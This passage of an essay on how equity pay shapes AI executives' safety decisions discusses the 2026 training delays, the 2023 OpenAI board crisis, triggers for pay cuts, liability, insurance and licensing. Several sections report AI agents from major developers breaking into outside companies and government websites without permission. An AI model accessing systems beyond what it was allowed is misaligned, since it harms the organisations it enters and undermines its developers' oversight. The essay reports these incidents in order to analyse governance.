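and 56 to society as a whole. With a penalty of 80, they would be worth 10 to her. With her gain limited to 11, they would be worth only about 5.6, because a success would be less valuable to her. A limit on gains can therefore discourage a risky release while slightly weakening the reason to make it safer.

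### Mission and the fear of rivals

All of this assumes that money drives the decision, but Amodei gives other reasons. He writes that he went into AI because he hoped it would speed up medical research, and that he helped found Anthropic because a careful developer could improve how the industry behaved. He opposes stopping AI development altogether, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

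Someone who believes this might make the same decision even if they owned no shares. Suppose an executive expects that if she waits, a less careful rival will release a similar model with a 12% chance of causing the same disaster. Her own model has a 10% chance of causing it. If releasing now would lead the rival to hold back, it would reduce the expected harm to outsiders from 120 to 100. She would be releasing to protect the public, and no limit on her pay would stop her. Executives at the rival may well be making the same calculation about her company.

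But a person with $20 billion in her company's shares has a financial reason to believe that the world is safer if the company stays ahead. The Indian loan officers in the earlier experiment judged the same loans to be less risky when their pay penalized them less for defaults. A smaller financial stake might lead a sincere executive to look harder at whether her rivals are really more dangerous. Amodei (2026) also warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that commercial incentives could spur a "race to the bottom".

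### The delays of autumn 2026

Two companies that pay largely in equity have recently held back work that could have made them money. On 28 September, OpenAI said it was delaying a model called GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised concerns. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models the week before.

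On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of training for its next model from November to January. The company is using the time to protect its models better against theft and to work on their alignment, meaning how well their behaviour matches human values. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that more than 100 additional employees are moving to safety projects, and that Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Amodei considers the six-week delay substantial because the leading American developers are often only a few months apart. He could extend it if he isn't satisfied with progress by January, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026).

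So large shareholdings don't make slowing down impossible. It is harder to say whether either company acted against its shareholders' interests. OpenAI's decision came after its agents had broken into another AI company, Hugging Face, and entered government websites without permission. Another break-in could have brought lawsuits and stricter laws, so a purely selfish owner might also have wanted to wait.

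Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning of the announcement, according to the sceptical Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker*. That would have added more than $1 billion to Amodei's stake. Index funds had to buy the shares that day for unrelated reasons, so the announcement may not have caused the rise, but investors clearly didn't treat the delay as a serious loss.

Tech Trenches also points out that nobody outside Anthropic can confirm the original date or see when training starts. Anthropic had already told investors in its October filing that it had delayed a training run by more than a month. This disclosure makes the news less dramatic but more believable, because a false statement in a prospectus can lead to legal trouble.

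An earlier decision is better evidence of a real sacrifice. Amodei says that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026, probably giving up much of a lead of several months, and that it has given up revenue at many other points. These are his own estimates. Mowshowitz drew nearly the opposite impression from the company's filing. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, he argues that the filing plays down Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety and leaves most of the slowing down to an industry-wide agreement.

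Six weeks is also short compared with what some critics want. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, calls Amodei's plan a step in the right direction, but he thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. A delay that long could cost shareholders most of the value of their shares, and nothing that happened in 2026 shows whether executives would accept it.

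### The staff revolt at OpenAI

Equity can also affect decisions through the staff. In November 2023 the board of the non-profit that controlled OpenAI fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, unless he returned. He was back within days, and most of the directors who had fired him left.

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, treats this as a case of profit overpowering a company's mission. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales used the term "amoral drift" to describe how listed companies lose their social commitments. In their account, a bidder offers to buy a company and raise its profits by letting it pollute more. Each small shareholder knows that her decision won't settle the outcome, so she sells without feeling responsible. Directors who want to keep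 their jobs then make the company pollute more themselves.

OpenAI's investors couldn't vote out its board, so ordinary shareholders posed little threat to it. The chapter argues that the threat came instead from "superstakeholders", people and companies that provide something essential and also own a large claim on future profits. OpenAI's staff had skills that were very hard to replace. Microsoft supplied the computing power, and Altman had once said that OpenAI's work would be effectively paralysed without it.

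The staff also had a lot of money at stake that month. They were waiting to sell some of their equity to outside investors, and after the firing some investors were pulling out or thinking of valuing the equity at zero. The sale went ahead after Altman returned. It closed in February 2024 and valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier.

The chapter says its account is partly speculation, and the staff had other reasons to revolt. Many were loyal to Altman. The board had explained very little and had not publicly named any danger he was ignoring, so the staff weren't choosing between their shares and a known threat to the public. Microsoft's technology chief had also promised to match their pay, so leaving would have cost them much less. The episode is strong evidence that staff can defeat a board, but weaker evidence that money was their motive.

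Amodei is more hopeful about what scarce talent can do. He says that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which then become more interested in the practice. This is a chief executive's account of his own success, but it fits the news that researchers' concerns helped to delay GPT-6.1 Astra. Staff who can force a board to bring back a chief executive can also refuse to work on a model they consider dangerous, although equity makes refusing expensive for them.

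Anthropic's listing has protected it against the takeovers that worried Hart and Zingales. The founders control 50.1% of the votes on most matters through a special share, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the board. But the company also created a class of shares that lets employees vote on a limited set of matters, and on Mowshowitz's reading the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. If he is right, people with a very large financial stake in the company can overrule trustees who have none.

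According to the chapter, start-ups pay in equity because they have little else to offer. Anthropic is no longer in that position, having raised more than $81 billion in its offering, according to CNBC's *Anthropic IPO live updates* (2026). It could afford to pay many more people in cash, but it has other uses for the money. Mowshowitz puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion.

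### What could trigger a cut in pay?

A malus rule for AI developers needs a trigger that reflects danger to the public and that someone outside the company can check. Four events are plausible candidates.

| Trigger | Who could check it | How executives could get around it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Breach of the company's own safety framework | Outside evaluators with access to internal records | Write weaker or vaguer commitments |
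| Late report of an incident | A regulator that compares the report with company logs and the victim's account | Avoid investigating, so that there is nothing to report |
| Unauthorised access to outside systems by a model | The victim, or reviewers who read the logs of tests | Search fewer logs, or dispute which model was responsible |
| Serious findings by an auditor | The auditor, and a regulator that reviews its work | Choose a lenient auditor or restrict what it sees |

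**Unauthorised access** looks like the most objective trigger. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists several cases from 2026. Hugging Face detected a break-in to its systems about a week before OpenAI said its models were responsible. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had broken into three organisations. After the Wall Street Journal asked, Google disclosed in September that Gemini had broken into three companies in May.

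If a rule had cut executives' pay for every known break-in, Anthropic's executives would have lost money because their company searched for break-ins and found them, while executives at a company that searched less carefully might have kept their bonuses. Nothing public suggests that pay influenced when any of these companies disclosed a break-in, but a badly designed rule could give the next company that finds one a reason not to disclose it.

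It can also be unclear which developer's AI caused an incident. When AI agents tried to hack a Canadian government website, Transluce, a research lab, found that their tactics resembled those of OpenAI's agents but did not confidently attribute the attempts to OpenAI. Executives with millions of dollars of pay at stake would have a strong reason to contest such a tentative finding.

A better rule would punish late reporting of an incident instead of the incident itself. Suppose an executive learns of a break-in that nobody else has noticed. If reporting it costs her a $1 million bonus and she has a one-in-four chance of being caught if she hides it, the penalty for hiding it must exceed $4 million to make reporting the better choice for her. If a prompt report costs her nothing, a much smaller penalty is enough.

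An executive might still prefer not to find out about accidents, so the company would also need a duty to look for them, and outsiders would need to check a sample of its logs. An executive who recklessly caused an accident but reported it on time would keep her bonus, so the rule couldn't be the only punishment for the accident.

A company writes its own safety framework, so if a rule punishes executives for breaches, they might stop making the framework stricter. In November Anthropic raised the standards it must meet before training its next model. If breaking those standards cost executives their shares, each stricter standard would give them another way to lose money.

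The wording can also be hard to police. Anthropic has promised to wait 14 days before it uses a newly trained model for research that would make later models more capable, but it will allow safety research during that time. Tech Trenches objects that the company decides which research counts as safety research. Minimum standards in law would deal with part of this problem, because executives couldn't weaken them.

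Executives' pay could depend on what independent evaluators find. Amodei wants such evaluators to work inside AI developers with access like an employee's, and Anthropic has begun working with some. They could catch things no outsider would see. But evaluators would come under pressure to soften a report that could cost executives millions, especially if the company could replace them the next year.

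Auditors would also have to judge how well a company handles its problems instead of counting them. Anthropic says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its systems. A company that had found only 100 might be safer, or it might have searched less thoroughly.

The Harvard Law Review chapter considers giving staff more or fewer shares depending on whether the company meets its safety goals and avoids accidents. It doubts that the board should measure the results, since the board may itself have drifted from those goals, and prefers an outside body similar to Anthropic's trust. It also cites research finding that executives nearly always meet the environmental and social goals tied to their pay.

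Awards of this kind usually pay out after three years, but the worst dangers may take much longer to appear, and recruits would dislike waiting decades to be paid. The awards would also be in shares, so staff who met the safety goals would gain most if the company also grew as fast as possible.

Of the four triggers, late reporting seems the most workable. It depends mainly on dates, and it doesn't punish a company for looking.

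### Liability, insurance and licences

Making companies pay for the harm they cause would change executives' incentives without regulating their pay. Suppose a court ordered Anthropic to pay $100 billion in damages and its value fell by the same amount. Amodei would lose about $1.3 billion, more than 70 times his 2025 pay, and every employee with shares would lose in proportion. Equity pay encourages risk-taking when outsiders bear the harm, but under this rule it would pass the cost on to the people who made the decision.

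CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the company warned investors it could face lawsuits over harm from its models. But victims would have to show which model harmed them and prove that the developer was legally at fault, which could take years. Liability also stops adding to shareholders' losses once the damage exceeds what the company is worth, as it does in the example.

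Compulsory insurance could fill that gap. If the company had to insure the full 1,000 before a release, and the insurer charged exactly the expected cost, the premium at a 10% risk would be

$$0.1 \times 1{,}000 = 100.$$

The release would earn the shareholders 8 before paying the premium, so they would wait. At a 1% risk, the premium would be 10 and the release would earn 18.8 before paying it, so they would go ahead. Both decisions match the public's interest, and nobody needs to know how rich or cautious the executive is.

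Insurers have almost no history to use in estimating the risk from AI, and they might refuse to cover the largest losses. The United States dealt with a similar problem in nuclear power by requiring operators to buy about $500 million of private cover for each site. If an accident at any plant costs more than that, all the operators share the excess, up to a legal maximum. AI developers could form a similar pool, which would give each of them a reason to watch the others. Insurers still wouldn't charge for the risk of a disaster that killed everyone, because nobody would be left to make a claim.

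A catastrophe bond spreads risk among investors, who earn a higher rate of interest but lose their money if a defined disaster happens. A rule could require an AI developer to issue bonds that would compensate the public after a serious AI accident. If investors thought an accident had become more likely, the price of the bonds would fall. A board could tie executives' pay to that price, much as Bolton, Mehran and Shapiro suggested tying bank executives' pay to the cost of insuring the bank's debt. Pay would then fall when investors saw more danger, before anyone was hurt.

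But catastrophe bonds usually cover storms and earthquakes, which scientists can measure. Investors and victims might argue for years over whether a model had caused a cyberattack. The whole market is also worth only tens of billions of dollars, far less than the damage a very large accident could do.

The Harvard Law Review chapter describes two other kinds of bond. A company wouldn't have to repay one of them if it met its social goals. The other would turn into shares if the founders abandoned the mission, which would dilute everyone else's holdings. A developer could use the money it raised to pay staff in cash, and any staff who owned shares would lose something by pushing for profit. The main uncertainty, according to the chapter, is whether enough investors would accept such terms.

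With licensing, a regulator doesn't need to influence anyone's motives, because it can forbid a release that it considers too dangerous. Licensing can also prevent a disaster that would leave nobody to punish. In June 2026 Amodei called for mandatory testing of models for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and for government power to block dangerous models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). His November proposal would let regulators stop a company from training a model or using it internally, as well as from selling it. Axios expected critics to accuse Anthropic of wanting strict rules to protect its lead.

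A licensing regulator would have to distinguish a 1% risk from a 5% risk, though neither it nor the developer can measure such risks well. It would also rely heavily on tests run by the developer's own staff and on warnings they chose to pass on. Pay rules could do more good if applied to those staff than to the chief executive. A ban on bonuses for meeting a release date, cash pay for the people who judge risk, and a penalty for late reports would each make the regulator more likely to hear about a problem before it decided.
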